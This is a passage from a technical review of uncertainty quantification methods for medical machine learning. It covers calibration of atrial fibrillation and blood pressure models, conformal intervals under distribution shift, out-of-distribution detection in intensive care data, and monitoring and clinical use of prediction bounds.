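Bench and colleagues used photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, as smartwatches and hospital oximeters do. In the first of their two tasks, networks had to recognize atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 25-second recordings from a wrist device. The researchers trained AlexNet, a fairly generic network, and XResNet, a larger one, on recordings from 88 people. QUMPHY, the European project behind the work, presents the same comparison in its *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026).

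The eight techniques were an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, quantile regression, conformal prediction, Venn–Abers prediction, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The first three also learned a noise level for the logits. Quantile regression and standard conformal prediction applied only to the second task, estimating blood pressure. The table gives the ECE for atrial fibrillation for all test recordings, and separately for those with normal and abnormal rhythms.

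| Method | XResNet, all | AlexNet, all | AlexNet, normal only | AlexNet, fibrillation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.158 |
| Dropout | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.222 |
| Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.026 | 0.237 |
| Dropout + temperature scaling | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| Dropout + isotonic regression | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.229 | 0.338 |
| Ensemble + temperature scaling | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.099 |
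| Ensemble + isotonic regression | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.238 | 0.346 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.245 | 0.295 |

With AlexNet, dropout followed by isotonic regression reduced the overall error from 0.122 to 0.048. Dropout alone accounted for about two thirds of this improvement. None of the techniques much changed how well the networks separated the two rhythms. The AUC-ROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for AlexNet and between 0.84 and 0.86 for XResNet.

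Temperature scaling barely improved ECE, but it reduced the AlexNet ensemble's average log loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) from 0.927 to 0.734. Log loss is a proper score that rises steeply when a network is very confident and wrong. Temperature scaling probably helped by lowering the confidence of those wrong predictions.

Another measure in the study, the uncertainty calibration error, ranked the techniques almost in reverse. It compares half the entropy of each prediction, in bits, with the share of wrong predictions. These quantities can differ even when a network is calibrated. At 70% confidence, a calibrated network is wrong 30% of the time, but half its entropy is 0.44, so its error is 0.14. The recalibrated networks scored between 0.12 and 0.16. Bench and colleagues also attribute the odd ranking to this mismatch, and other teams have little reason to use the measure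 for yes-or-no outcomes.

### A test that calibrated classifiers fail

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would generally fail the within-class test reported in the last two columns of the table. Those columns therefore do not establish that isotonic regression harmed calibration for both rhythms, although Bench and colleagues conclude that recalibration improves the overall result at the expense of reliability within each class.

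Suppose a network gives 100 recordings a 30% probability of atrial fibrillation, and 30 of them have it. The network is perfectly calibrated, since it classifies all 100 as normal with 70% confidence and is right about 70 of them. On the 30 recordings with atrial fibrillation, its confidence is still 70% but it is always wrong, so the calibration error is 0.70. On the 70 normal recordings it is always right, so the error is 0.30.

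The test selects recordings by their true class, which the network didn't have when it made its predictions. A calibrated network can pass in both classes if its predictions are all certain and correct, or if its uncertain predictions balance, with as many recordings at 70% as at 30%, as many at 60% as at 40%, and so on. Such a balance is unlikely when only 38% of the recordings show atrial fibrillation.

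This effect would produce values close to the reported 0.229 and 0.338. After isotonic regression, AlexNet classified 95% of normal recordings correctly but only 36% of those with atrial fibrillation, so an average confidence of about 70% in both groups would give errors of about that size. The ordinary AlexNet did better within both classes only because it was overconfident.

This also weakens one of the study's recommendations, to use XResNet ensembles with or without temperature scaling. Bench and colleagues judged them the best calibrated because their average errors within the two true classes were low. A fairer test would group recordings by something known when the network makes its prediction, such as signal quality, age or device.

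However, the table shows that the AlexNet dropout model recognized 54% of recordings with atrial fibrillation at the usual 50% threshold before isotonic regression and 36% afterwards. Since the ranking of recordings hardly changed, a lower threshold could recover the lost detections. A hospital that recalibrates a classifier should therefore choose its alarm threshold again.

All these figures come from 24 test subjects, 19 with atrial fibrillation and 5 without. The five without it supplied 9,580 of the 15,377 recordings, so one person with an unusual pulse could change the ranking of methods. The small differences between ensembles and dropout are not a good basis for choosing between them.

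### Blood pressure in known and new patients

In the second task, the networks estimated a surgical patient's current blood pressure from ten seconds of PPG signal. A sensor inside an artery supplied the correct values. Bench and colleagues tested each method on two versions of the data. In one, all 1,293 test patients had also contributed other recordings to the training and calibration sets. In the other, they trained on 1,158 patients, calibrated on 45 others and tested on another 144.

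The table shows the results for systolic pressure with XResNet. The intervals have a target coverage of 68.3%, the share of a Gaussian within one standard deviation of its mean.

| Method | Average error, known patients (mmHg) | Average error, new patients (mmHg) | Coverage, known | Coverage, new | ENCE, known | ENCE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with noise output | 9.28 | 12.41 | 65.5% | 64.9% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
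| Dropout | 8.38 | 12.54 | 74.1% | 67.4% | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble | 8.64 | 12.32 | 75.6% | 68.3% | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Quantile regression | 9.38 | 12.59 | 65.2% | 64.9% | 0.139 | 0.099 |
| Ordinary network, conformal | 9.28 | 12.41 | 68.3% | 58.9% | 0.073 | 0.231 |
| Quantile regression, conformal | 9.38 | 12.59 | 67.0% | 60.8% | 0.093 | 0.173 |

Whether a patient was in the training data mattered far more than the choice of method. Always predicting the training patients' median pressure gives an average error of 14.9 mmHg. The best network reduced this by 44% for known patients but by only 17% for new ones. If the errors are Gaussian, a 95% interval for a new patient has to extend about 30 mmHg each way. Intervals that wide can be of little use for treatment even if their coverage is excellent.

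On known patients, dropout and ensembles gave the most accurate estimates, but their intervals were too wide, probably because of averaging. The average of five networks is more accurate than a typical member, but the law of total variance adds the members' disagreement to their noise. If each member's σ already matches its own errors, the total is too large for the average's smaller errors. The ordinary network and quantile regression gave intervals that were slightly too narrow. Conformal calibration corrected both problems almost exactly.

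On new patients, conformal calibration worsened coverage, from about 65% to 59% for the ordinary network and 61% for quantile regression. This surprised Bench and colleagues, who suggest that the calibration and test patients were too different or that the implementation was faulty. They draw no firm conclusion about which method is best for new patients.

The small number of calibration patients may be enough to explain the shortfalls of 9.4 and 7.5 percentage points. The 45 patients supplied 16,200 recordings, but if each patient's errors were nearly identical, the formula from the previous section would give coverage a standard deviation of about 7 points. Having only 144 test patients would add some more variation, so shortfalls of this size are not very unusual. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression used the same 45 patients and also made the intervals too narrow, as one would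 expect if those patients happened to be easy to predict. A general fault in the software is less likely, because conformal calibration worked on known patients. At the higher target of 95.4%, the conformal intervals for new patients' systolic pressure still covered about 95% of readings.

The best model also depends on the score used. Selecting by ENCE, Bench and colleagues chose AlexNet with quantile regression and isotonic regression for known patients. Its ENCE for systolic pressure was 0.016, but its average error was 10.5 mmHg, compared with 8.4 mmHg for XResNet with dropout. A hospital would do better to start with the more accurate network and correct its variances. The CRPS adds little to the average error, because it was between 70 and 72% of that error in every comparison, and a correct Gaussian forecast would give 71%.

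### Turning reconstruction error into an interval

A hospital that already has a forecasting network may not want to retrain it. Wang and colleagues instead train a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the patient's recent vital signs from the forecaster's internal features. The decoder is trained on the same patients as the forecaster, so it should reconstruct familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The method keeps a separate reconstruction error for each input, because an average could hide a sudden peak in heart rate.

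Wang and colleagues offer two ways to convert these errors into an interval. One uses a Gaussian copula, which describes how several quantities vary together regardless of their individual distributions. The software ranks the reconstruction errors and the forecast errors separately among the validation cases, converts each rank to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, and fits a joint Gaussian to the converted errors.

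Suppose there is only one reconstruction error, and its correlation with the forecast error is 0.6 after conversion. A patient whose reconstruction error is at the 90th percentile has a converted value of 1.28. For such patients, the converted forecast error has a mean of 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.77 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so its 95% quantile is 0.77 + 1.645 × 0.8 = 2.09. The half-width of the interval is therefore the 98th percentile of past forecast errors. For a patient at the 10th percentile of reconstruction error, it is the 71st percentile.

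The alternative, a nearest-neighbor method, finds the validation cases with reconstruction errors most similar to the patient's and applies the conformal rule to their forecast errors alone. Neither version keeps the conformal guarantee. The copula depends on its Gaussian assumption, and a patient isn't exchangeable with cases the software picked for resembling that patient.

The researchers tested both versions on intensive care data, with a 95% target. They forecast minute-by-minute vital signs up to three minutes ahead for 121 patients from MIMIC, and hourly blood pressure, heart rate and urine output up to three hours ahead for 2,485 patients from the PhysioNet Challenge 2012. They compared their methods with normalized conformal intervals based on dropout, variational and evidential networks, among others, but not with deep ensembles or quantile regression.

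On the minute data, the copula and nearest-neighbor methods had the best overall scores, with slightly wider intervals than the alternatives. On the hourly data, the copula was best and nearest neighbors had poorer coverage. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the hourly data having a smaller validation set and errors closer to Gaussian, and to the minute data containing short-term patterns that recur in other cases.

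The size of the validation set is the most convincing reason. The method usually sets the number of neighbors to the square root of the number of validation cases. This gives 94 neighbors for the minute data, which had 8,765 cases, but only 35 for the hourly data, which had 1,244. With only 35 neighbors, a 95% interval depends on the single largest error. The researchers therefore used 80 neighbors for the hourly data. These made up 6% of the cases, compared with 1% for the minute data, so they resembled the patient less closely.

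The evidence about Gaussian errors is weaker. A standard test statistic for departure from a Gaussian was 1.5 on the hourly data and 2.4 on the minute data. But this statistic grows with the number of cases when the errors aren't Gaussian, so the larger dataset may have scored higher for that reason alone. The results within the minute data are more informative. The copula did worst there at the two-minute forecast, where the statistic was 3.3. To separate the three explanations, someone would have to thin the minute data to hourly values, or shrink its validation set, and repeat the test.

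The overall score also weights coverage heavily. It is the sum of the interval's width (as a share of the variable's range), the average distance of the misses, and 1,000 times the squared coverage error. Coverage of 93% instead of the intended 95.1% therefore adds 0.44 to the score, as much as widening every interval by 44% of the variable's range. The published charts rescale the results so that the best method is always 0 and the worst is 1, so a reader can't tell whether the copula's advantage is large enough to matter. The copula is still the safer choice of the two because it did well on both datasets.

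### Ensembles or dropout

De Jong and colleagues reviewed 53 biosignal papers from before 2024 and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most popular method. They list 20 papers that used it, 8 that used ensembles and only 3 that recalibrated the probabilities afterwards. Their search found no papers on conformal prediction, although they mention several that it missed.

The reviewers nevertheless recommend ensembles. For classification, they advise combining an ensemble with recalibration. For forecasting a value, they advise an ensemble of networks that also predict noise. They know of no method that consistently does better, but they found few direct comparisons on biosignals and based part of their case on results from computer vision.

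De Jong and colleagues also criticize how researchers evaluate these methods. About a third of the papers used uncertainty to withhold doubtful predictions, and some tested this at only one threshold. In one study of epilepsy recordings, a Bayesian method was up to 1 percentage point more accurate than an ordinary network, but it withheld predictions for up to 15 percentage points more of the cases. A comparison at one threshold can't show which network is better, so they recommend plotting accuracy against the share of cases the network still classifies.

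Some but not all later comparisons support ensembles. In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) tested five methods on the same network design, which could give one ECG several diagnoses. Ensemble-based methods gave more robust uncertainty estimates than single networks or methods that rely on random passes. The team also tested the networks on ECGs from outside the training data, which only one of the seven earlier ECG studies they list had done. All current methods had limitations, especially on data from a different source.

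For heart murmurs, whether ensembles or dropout gave better-calibrated probabilities depended on the network. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared the two methods on heart sounds with four kinds of added noise. With HMS-Net, the average ECE was 0.314 for ensembles and 0.328 for dropout. With a recurrent network, it was 0.222 for ensembles and 0.210 for dropout. These differences are small compared with the errors themselves, and a clinician couldn't rely on the probabilities from any of the four combinations without recalibration.

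The amount of computation required may decide which method to use. Training several networks is a burden if each patient needs a personal model, as in many brain–computer interfaces. De Jong and colleagues warn that dropout may be too slow for continuous ECG or brain monitoring because it runs the network many times.

For small networks, the reviewers suggest sampling the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo. In a study of imagined movements, this worked better than an ensemble for one network design, but the two methods did not differ significantly for another. Sampling may be worth trying when a diagnosis can wait for hours.

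### Glucose forecasts and the missing noise output

A comparison can also be unfair because one method estimates only part of the uncertainty. Tan and McBeth (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, forecast glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead for 25 people with type 1 diabetes. They used three types of network, each with either Monte Carlo dropout or an evidential output. Their baseline was Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model with a formula for its uncertainty. The table shows results for 30-minute forecasts from networks that also received heart rate. Calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, and the last column gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error.

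| Model | Average relative error | Calibration error | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, dropout | 4.50% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Transformer, evidential | 4.14% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (recurrent network), dropout | 4.66% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| LSTM, evidential | 4.24% | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Ridge regression | 5.69% | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Tan and McBeth conclude that the evidential transformer is the best of these models. Its uncertainty estimates are clearly better, but this doesn't show that evidential learning beats dropout, because they trained the dropout networks on squared error without a noise output. The spread of those networks' predictions therefore reflects only epistemic uncertainty, while the evidential networks' intervals also include noise. Bench and colleagues gave their dropout networks a noise output, and those networks had good coverage on new patients.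 A fair test for glucose would also give the dropout networks a noise output.

The good results from evidential networks are compatible with the earlier criticism of them, which concerned only the epistemic part of their uncertainty. Tan and McBeth rightly use the total uncertainty, and they criticize an earlier glucose model whose intervals included only the epistemic part.

The test also used later readings from the same 25 people, so it provides little evidence of how the intervals would perform for someone new. The methods were almost equal in clinical accuracy, since 96.8% of forecasts from both transformers were in the zone that diabetes specialists consider risk-free.

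### Matching the method to the task

These comparisons differ too much in data and scores to give a single ranking, but they suggest a reasonable first choice for common situations. Patient numbers in the table are rough guides and refer to people, not recordings.

| Task | Data and computing | Method to try first | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating or forecasting a value | At least 100 calibration patients; enough computing for five networks | Ensemble with noise outputs, then conformal calibration | Bench and colleagues did not test this exact combination |
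| Estimating or forecasting a value | At least 100 calibration patients; one network | Quantile regression or a noise output, then conformal calibration | Conformal calibration worked on known patients but not on new ones, with only 45 for calibration |
| Estimating or forecasting a value | Fewer than 100 calibration patients | Ensemble or dropout with noise outputs; use the held-out patients mainly to check coverage | One dataset of surgical patients, with one setting for each method |
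| Adding intervals to an existing vital-sign forecaster | Over 1,000 validation cases; one extra network | Reconstruction error with a Gaussian copula | One study by Wang and colleagues, without ensembles or quantile regression |
| Classifying a heart rhythm or predicting an event | Hundreds of calibration patients; several networks | Ensemble with isotonic regression, then a new alarm threshold | 24 test subjects for the wrist recordings; ECG results favor ensembles but don't test this combination |
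| Classifying a heart rhythm or predicting an event | Few calibration patients; one network | Ordinary network with temperature scaling | Bench and colleagues tested temperature scaling only with dropout and ensembles |
| Forecasting glucose on a personal device | Weeks of data per person; one pass per forecast | Any network with a noise output, using only the total uncertainty | 25 people, all known to the network; no dropout network with a noise output |
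| Interpreting recordings when results can wait | Small network and dataset; long computing time | Markov chain Monte Carlo, with an ensemble for comparison | Very few biosignal studies |

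## Checking the bounds on new patients and hospitals

Intervals that reach their target coverage in one hospital can fall far below it in another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case for models of chronic kidney disease with a target of 90%. Coverage was 97% on data like the calibration set, but only 22 to 25% on patients from MIMIC. One of the models gave every MIMIC patient a single answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

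### How patients, devices and practices change

A *distribution shift* is a difference in patients, devices or practices between a model's training data and the setting where it is used. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs still have the same distribution of outcomes. This could happen when a hospital opens a trauma unit and starts admitting younger patients. In a *label shift*, the predicted event becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it show the same mix of inputs as before.

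In a *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. If doctors start giving a drug earlier, patients with the same chart at noon may have higher blood pressures at one o'clock than they used to.

New devices and coding rules can change the record without any change in the patients. A new oximeter might read two points lower, or a hospital might start coding sepsis more often because billing rules changed. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals can also differ both in the share of patients without a measurement and in the model's errors for those patients. A missing lactate result may be reassuring where doctors order the test only for patients they are worried about, but not where the laboratory closes at night.

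### Confident predictions for strange inputs

A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions that usually extend far beyond the training patients. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argue in *Trust Issues* that this is why networks can be very confident about patients unlike any in the training data.

Suppose a model calculates the log odds of death as −3 + 0.5 × lactate, with lactate in mmol/L. A patient with a lactate of 2 has a predicted risk of 12%. If another hospital's laboratory reports lactate in mg/dL, the same result is 18, and the predicted risk is 99.8%. The entropy falls from 0.53 to 0.025 bits, so the prediction looks much more certain.

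Disagreement between models may not reveal the mistake either. Suppose two models multiply lactate by 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5. With the correct units, they predict risks of 10% and 14%. With the wrong units, they predict 98.5% and almost 100%, so they agree more closely. Their log odds move further apart, from −2.2 and −1.8 to 4.2 and 7.8, but the usual measures of disagreement use the probabilities.

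### Looking for unfamiliar intensive care patients

Ulmer and colleagues tested this on 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. The networks predicted death in hospital from 588 statistics on 14 clinical variables in the first 48 hours. The team compared ordinary networks, dropout, a variational network and three kinds of ensemble. They scored each uncertainty estimate by its AUC-ROC, which here is the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one (0.5 for random guessing).

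One test multiplied a randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most scores fell well below 0.5 as the factor grew, as the lactate example would suggest. The variational network and the anchored ensemble were exceptions, but the variational network also predicted death poorly, with an AUC-ROC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III compared with about 0.85 for most of the others.

In another test, the researchers left a group of patients out of the training data and checked whether the networks were more uncertain about that group. They were for newborns only, who differed from the other patients on 70% of the inputs. When the researchers left out emergency admissions, the uncertainty estimates distinguished them from other patients barely better than guessing, and the AUC-ROC for predicting their deaths was only about 0.74. But emergency admissions made up 87% of the data, so having far fewer training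 patients may partly explain the low AUC-ROC.

Finally, they trained networks on one database and tested them on the other. Most networks failed to flag the new patients reliably, even though the two databases hardly overlapped when plotted. Yet most networks predicted deaths in the other database with an AUC-ROC of about 0.87, slightly better than in the database they were trained on. Flagging every new patient would have meant discarding many useful predictions.

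Two simple models that describe the inputs instead of predicting the outcome were better at detecting corrupted data and the other database, though they also missed most of the patient groups. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, similarly found that ensembles were best at tracking errors on ordinary test patients but poor at flagging unfamiliar ones.

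### Ensembles against distance-aware networks

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2025) compared an ensemble of eight transformers with a group of four SNGP transformers, which estimate distance from the training patients. The two methods predicted death equally well on the same kind of mortality task, using MIMIC-III. The researchers then replaced some or all of the measurements in the test patients' records, and flagged a patient if the uncertainty was higher than for 70% of unaltered test patients.

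| Replacement measurements | Altered patients missed by the ensemble | Altered patients missed by SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1.62% | Under 0.7% |
| Measurements from other patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |

SNGP did better, but this threshold also flags 30% of ordinary patients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients had records mixed up with other people's. SNGP would flag about 8 of those 10 and the ensemble about 7, but each would also flag about 297 ordinary patients.

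Lindenmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the altered records may also contain combinations of values that never occur in a real patient. Because a record assembled from several patients has no actual outcome, the test can't show whether the predictions were wrong.

*Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) attributes SNGP's advantage to its prior. An ensemble's prior is implicit in its design and starting weights, and training may not preserve it. SNGP has an explicit prior that moves predictions toward the average risk, with high uncertainty, for patients unlike any in the training data.

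Researchers predicted death from prostate cancer within 13 years for 7,664 men, 536 of whom died of it. An ensemble of 500 networks, a variational network and SNGP all had an AUC-ROC of about 0.86 and a calibration error of 0.011. But when the researchers ranked the men by epistemic uncertainty, log loss rose with uncertainty only for SNGP. Log loss fell for the other two methods, so their most uncertain predictions were better than their more certain ones.

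Part of this reversal probably arises because the study measured uncertainty as the variance of the log odds. If n similar patients have an event rate of p, the variance of their estimated log odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)). For 1,000 patients, that is 0.10 at a rate of 1% but 0.004 at 50%. Log loss is lower at 1% than at 50%, because the outcomes are easier to predict. Even a perfect estimate of the variance could therefore rank the patients in this apparently wrong order. Blattmann and colleagues give nearly the same formula but treat the effect as a bias.

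Their simulated data are more convincing because they made the amount of training data independent of the noise. SNGP's uncertainty closely followed how sparse the data were, while the other methods' estimates followed it only weakly. A version of SNGP was also among the best methods on Wizgall and colleagues' simulated outcomes.

### Finding errors as an epidemic changes

Dropout did well in a study of Mexican COVID-19 patients. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a classifier that learned from quarterly batches of data. For each training period, the researchers set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the dropout uncertainties. They then tested the classifier on data from other periods.

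Predictions for patients below the threshold consistently scored better on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. Their scores also hardly changed over time, and most errors were among the flagged patients. These results depend partly on how many patients the method flags. A threshold that flags 5% of patients in the training period could flag many more a year later.

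The results seem to contradict Ulmer and colleagues, who found that dropout was poor at detecting unfamiliar patients. They probably differ mainly because the Mexican study tested how well dropout detected wrong predictions, and a predicted risk near 50% is often wrong even for a familiar kind of patient. Dropout could therefore find many errors without recognizing unfamiliar patients. Comparing dropout with a threshold on the ordinary predicted probability would show how much dropout adds.

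Much of the difference in the ensemble results also comes from how the ensembles were tested. Ulmer's team and Lindenmeyer's team both used MIMIC-III, but Ulmer's changed one input at a time, while Lindenmeyer's could replace the whole record. The gap between SNGP and the ensemble must come from the methods, because Lindenmeyer's team tested both on the same altered patients. It is still uncertain whether SNGP would recognize real groups such as emergency admissions. Running it on Ulmer's groups and recording both the flags and the errors would be a good test.

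### Reweighting the calibration patients

If only the mix of patients has changed, a hospital can correct its conformal intervals without waiting for new outcomes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this by giving more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. The weight for a set of inputs x is

w(x) = frequency of x among new patients / frequency of x among calibration patients

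In the earlier example of hidden undercoverage, 10% of patients were in shock. Intervals extending 9.8 mmHg above and below the prediction covered 95% of stable patients and 45% of those in shock. At a new hospital where half the patients are in shock, average coverage would fall from 90% to 70%. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for patients in shock and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for stable patients.

The procedure sorts the calibration errors and adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error. The half-width is the error at which the running total reaches 90% of all the weights, including the new patient's own. In this example it is about 21 mmHg. Average coverage returns to 90%, but it is almost 100% for stable patients and 80% for those in shock. Calibrating the two groups separately would be better here, because 90% coverage in each group gives 90% for any mix of the two. Weighting is more useful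 when the hospitals differ on many inputs at once.

Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common formula for its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw². With 10 calibration patients in shock and 90 stable ones, this gives 36, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 36 equally weighted patients. A 90% interval is infinitely wide if the new patient's weight is more than 10% of the total, which here means a weight above about 11.

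To estimate the weights, the hospital needs the new patients' inputs but not their outcomes. It can train a classifier to distinguish new records from calibration records. If the classifier gives a record a probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p), apart from a constant that cancels out. If patients in shock are alike at both hospitals, and stable patients are too, the new hospital only has to share the proportion of its patients in shock. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest this approach for hospitals that can't share a sensitive characteristic of each patient.

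They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, aiming for 90% coverage. Under an artificial shift, coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the correct weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. But the data had only five inputs, and one of their classifiers could represent the shift exactly. Hospital records with hundreds of inputs would be a much harder test.

The method also requires new patients to resemble at least some of the calibration patients. If a classifier can separate two hospitals perfectly, p is 1 and the weights are infinite. This could easily happen with databases that overlap as little as MIMIC-III and eICU did in Ulmer and colleagues' plot.

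### When the weights are no help

Weighting fails when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, so a 90% interval extends 16.4 mmHg each way. A new treatment protocol then raises every patient's later pressure by 10 mmHg, with no change in the inputs. All the weights are 1, so the intervals stay the same, but coverage falls to 74%, and this drop can't be detected from the inputs alone.

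For a label shift, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe different weights, based on the outcome. If the sepsis rate doubles from 10% to 20% and septic patients look the same as before, calibration patients with sepsis get a weight of 2 and the others get 0.89. The hospital has to know or estimate the new sepsis rate, and the weights are valid only if nothing else has changed.

Collecting outcomes at the new hospital is safer. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that use gene activity to predict death from sepsis, holding out each of four patient cohorts in turn. Coverage varied substantially but came close to the 90% target when the researchers calibrated with outcomes from the held-out cohort.

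### Splitting by patient, hospital and date

Keeping each patient's recordings in one set tests the intervals on new patients from the same hospitals. To learn how the intervals will perform at a new hospital, a team also has to hold out whole hospitals. You et al. divided 82 eICU hospitals, with 106,488 patients, in ten different ways. Each time, they used separate hospitals to train, choose patient groups, calibrate and test.

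Splitting the data by date shows how quickly the intervals become outdated. For example, a team could train on records from 2022 and 2023, calibrate on 2024 and test on each quarter of 2025. A random split would mix the years and hide any gradual change. It is best to report results for new patients, new hospitals and later dates separately, because a model might pass one of these tests and fail another.

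### Coverage and width in each group

Pooling the test hospitals can hide coverage errors at individual hospitals. You et al. construct an example in which patients with a certain measurement have 80% coverage at one hospital and 100% at another, while patients without it have the reverse. Each group has exactly 90% coverage when the hospitals are pooled, but neither group has 90% at either hospital.

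Something similar happened in their real data. They calibrated separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement. For logistic regression, this reduced the larger of the two groups' coverage errors from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points when they pooled the hospitals, but by only about 0.45 points when they calculated the error within each hospital and then averaged.

As with the atrial fibrillation results, the groups should depend on what staff know at the time of the prediction, such as diagnosis, ward and which measurements are missing. Coverage among patients who later died is harder to interpret. For one of You and colleagues' models, the prediction sets had 89.5% coverage overall but included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died. The sets were therefore nearly useless for warning of death. This doesn't prove that the calibration was faulty, because fewer than 11% of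 patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would also give about 90% coverage. Calibrating by both risk and outcome raised coverage among those who died to 90.8%, but then 63.7% of all patients got a set containing both death and survival.

The team should report each group's coverage with an error bar, alongside the average interval width. If the intervals cover 42 of 50 patients in shock, coverage is 84%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71 to 92%, so the target of 90% is still plausible. If they cover 420 of 500, the confidence interval runs from about 81 to 87%, which is clear evidence of a shortfall. If each patient contributes several forecasts, the team should calculate the error bar by resampling whole patients, or whole hospitals if it wants to draw conclusions about other hospitals. With 20 groups, about one 95% error bar will miss the group's true coverage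 by chance, so the team should check a surprising result on new data.

### Corrupting the signals on purpose

A team can test what happens when a sensor or data feed fails by introducing artificial faults, such as changing the units of a laboratory value, disconnecting an ECG lead, adding movement noise or delaying the latest readings by an hour. If the model forecasts blood pressure, the patient's later blood pressure is still known, so the team can check whether the intervals widen enough to contain it.

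The bounds often won't widen when an input is faulty. Basic conformal intervals have a fixed width, and Ulmer and colleagues found that a network's uncertainty can fall when an input is absurd. Simple range checks before the prediction would catch a lactate of 18 in a field that rarely exceeds 15. A separate model of the inputs may catch less obvious faults. The team should record how often these checks stop bad predictions and how often they stop good ones.

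### Rechecking as outcomes arrive

After deployment, a hospital can monitor coverage for drops. A collapse like the one in the kidney disease study would show up very quickly. If coverage were still 90%, the chance of five or more misses among ten independent patients would be less than 0.2%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% is much harder and would take about 250 patients.

Blood pressure forecasts can be checked within hours, but predictions of death in hospital take longer to check. Suppose that a week after 100 patients were admitted, 60 have gone home, 5 have died and 35 are still in hospital, 10 of whom will die. The death rate among patients with known outcomes is 8%, but the final rate will be 15%. The hospital should therefore wait to check these predictions until every patient admitted in a given period has been followed for the same length of time. Meanwhile, it can track missing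 measurements, average predicted risks and the share of flagged patients, although these can't reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcome.

A harder problem is that treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of sepsis if untreated, and its alarm prompts doctors to give antibiotics that halve the risk. Only about 15 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 15%, doctors may stop treating such patients, and the sepsis rate will return to about 30%.

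A silent trial before launch avoids this, because the software records its predictions without showing them to staff. After launch, the hospital should record which treatments followed each prediction. Comparing treated with untreated patients isn't enough, since doctors tend to treat the sickest. Where ethical, hiding a random share of the predictions would give a fairer comparison.

When coverage falls, the hospital can recalibrate on recent patients or update the model. Healthcare in Europe's *Responsible deployment of medical AI* describes a study in which updating models whenever the data drifted helped prevent harm from data shifts during COVID-19 and improved performance over time. Models built for one type of hospital also did better than models that used data from all types. An updated model makes different errors, so its intervals need a new calibration set. Adaptive conformal inference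 can adjust the intervals continuously instead, but these adjustments also have to wait until outcomes are known.

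## Putting the bounds into clinical use

A hospital can display a bound next to the prediction, use it to prompt another measurement, or let the software withhold the prediction and refer the patient to a clinician. Withholding predictions is called *abstention*, or selective prediction. In the interview study *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that current software lacks this option: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

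### From a bound to an action

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who gives a drug only if a measurement exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg and a wearable device estimates 145. Without a bound, the clinician knows only that the pressure is probably above the limit. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the 95% interval runs from 125 to 165 and the chance that the pressure exceeds the limit is 69%, so the clinician might measure again. If the standard deviation is 2 mmHg, the interval runs from 141 to 149 and the chance is 99.4%.

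That last figure depends on the interval being correct. If the range from 141 to 149 really contains the pressure only 80% of the time, the chance of unnecessary treatment is about 5%.

A second reading from the same device may not help much. If the network consistently misreads this patient's pulse, it will probably repeat the error, so a cuff measurement would be better. An interval that crosses the limit doesn't rule out treating now, because that decision depends on the average risk.

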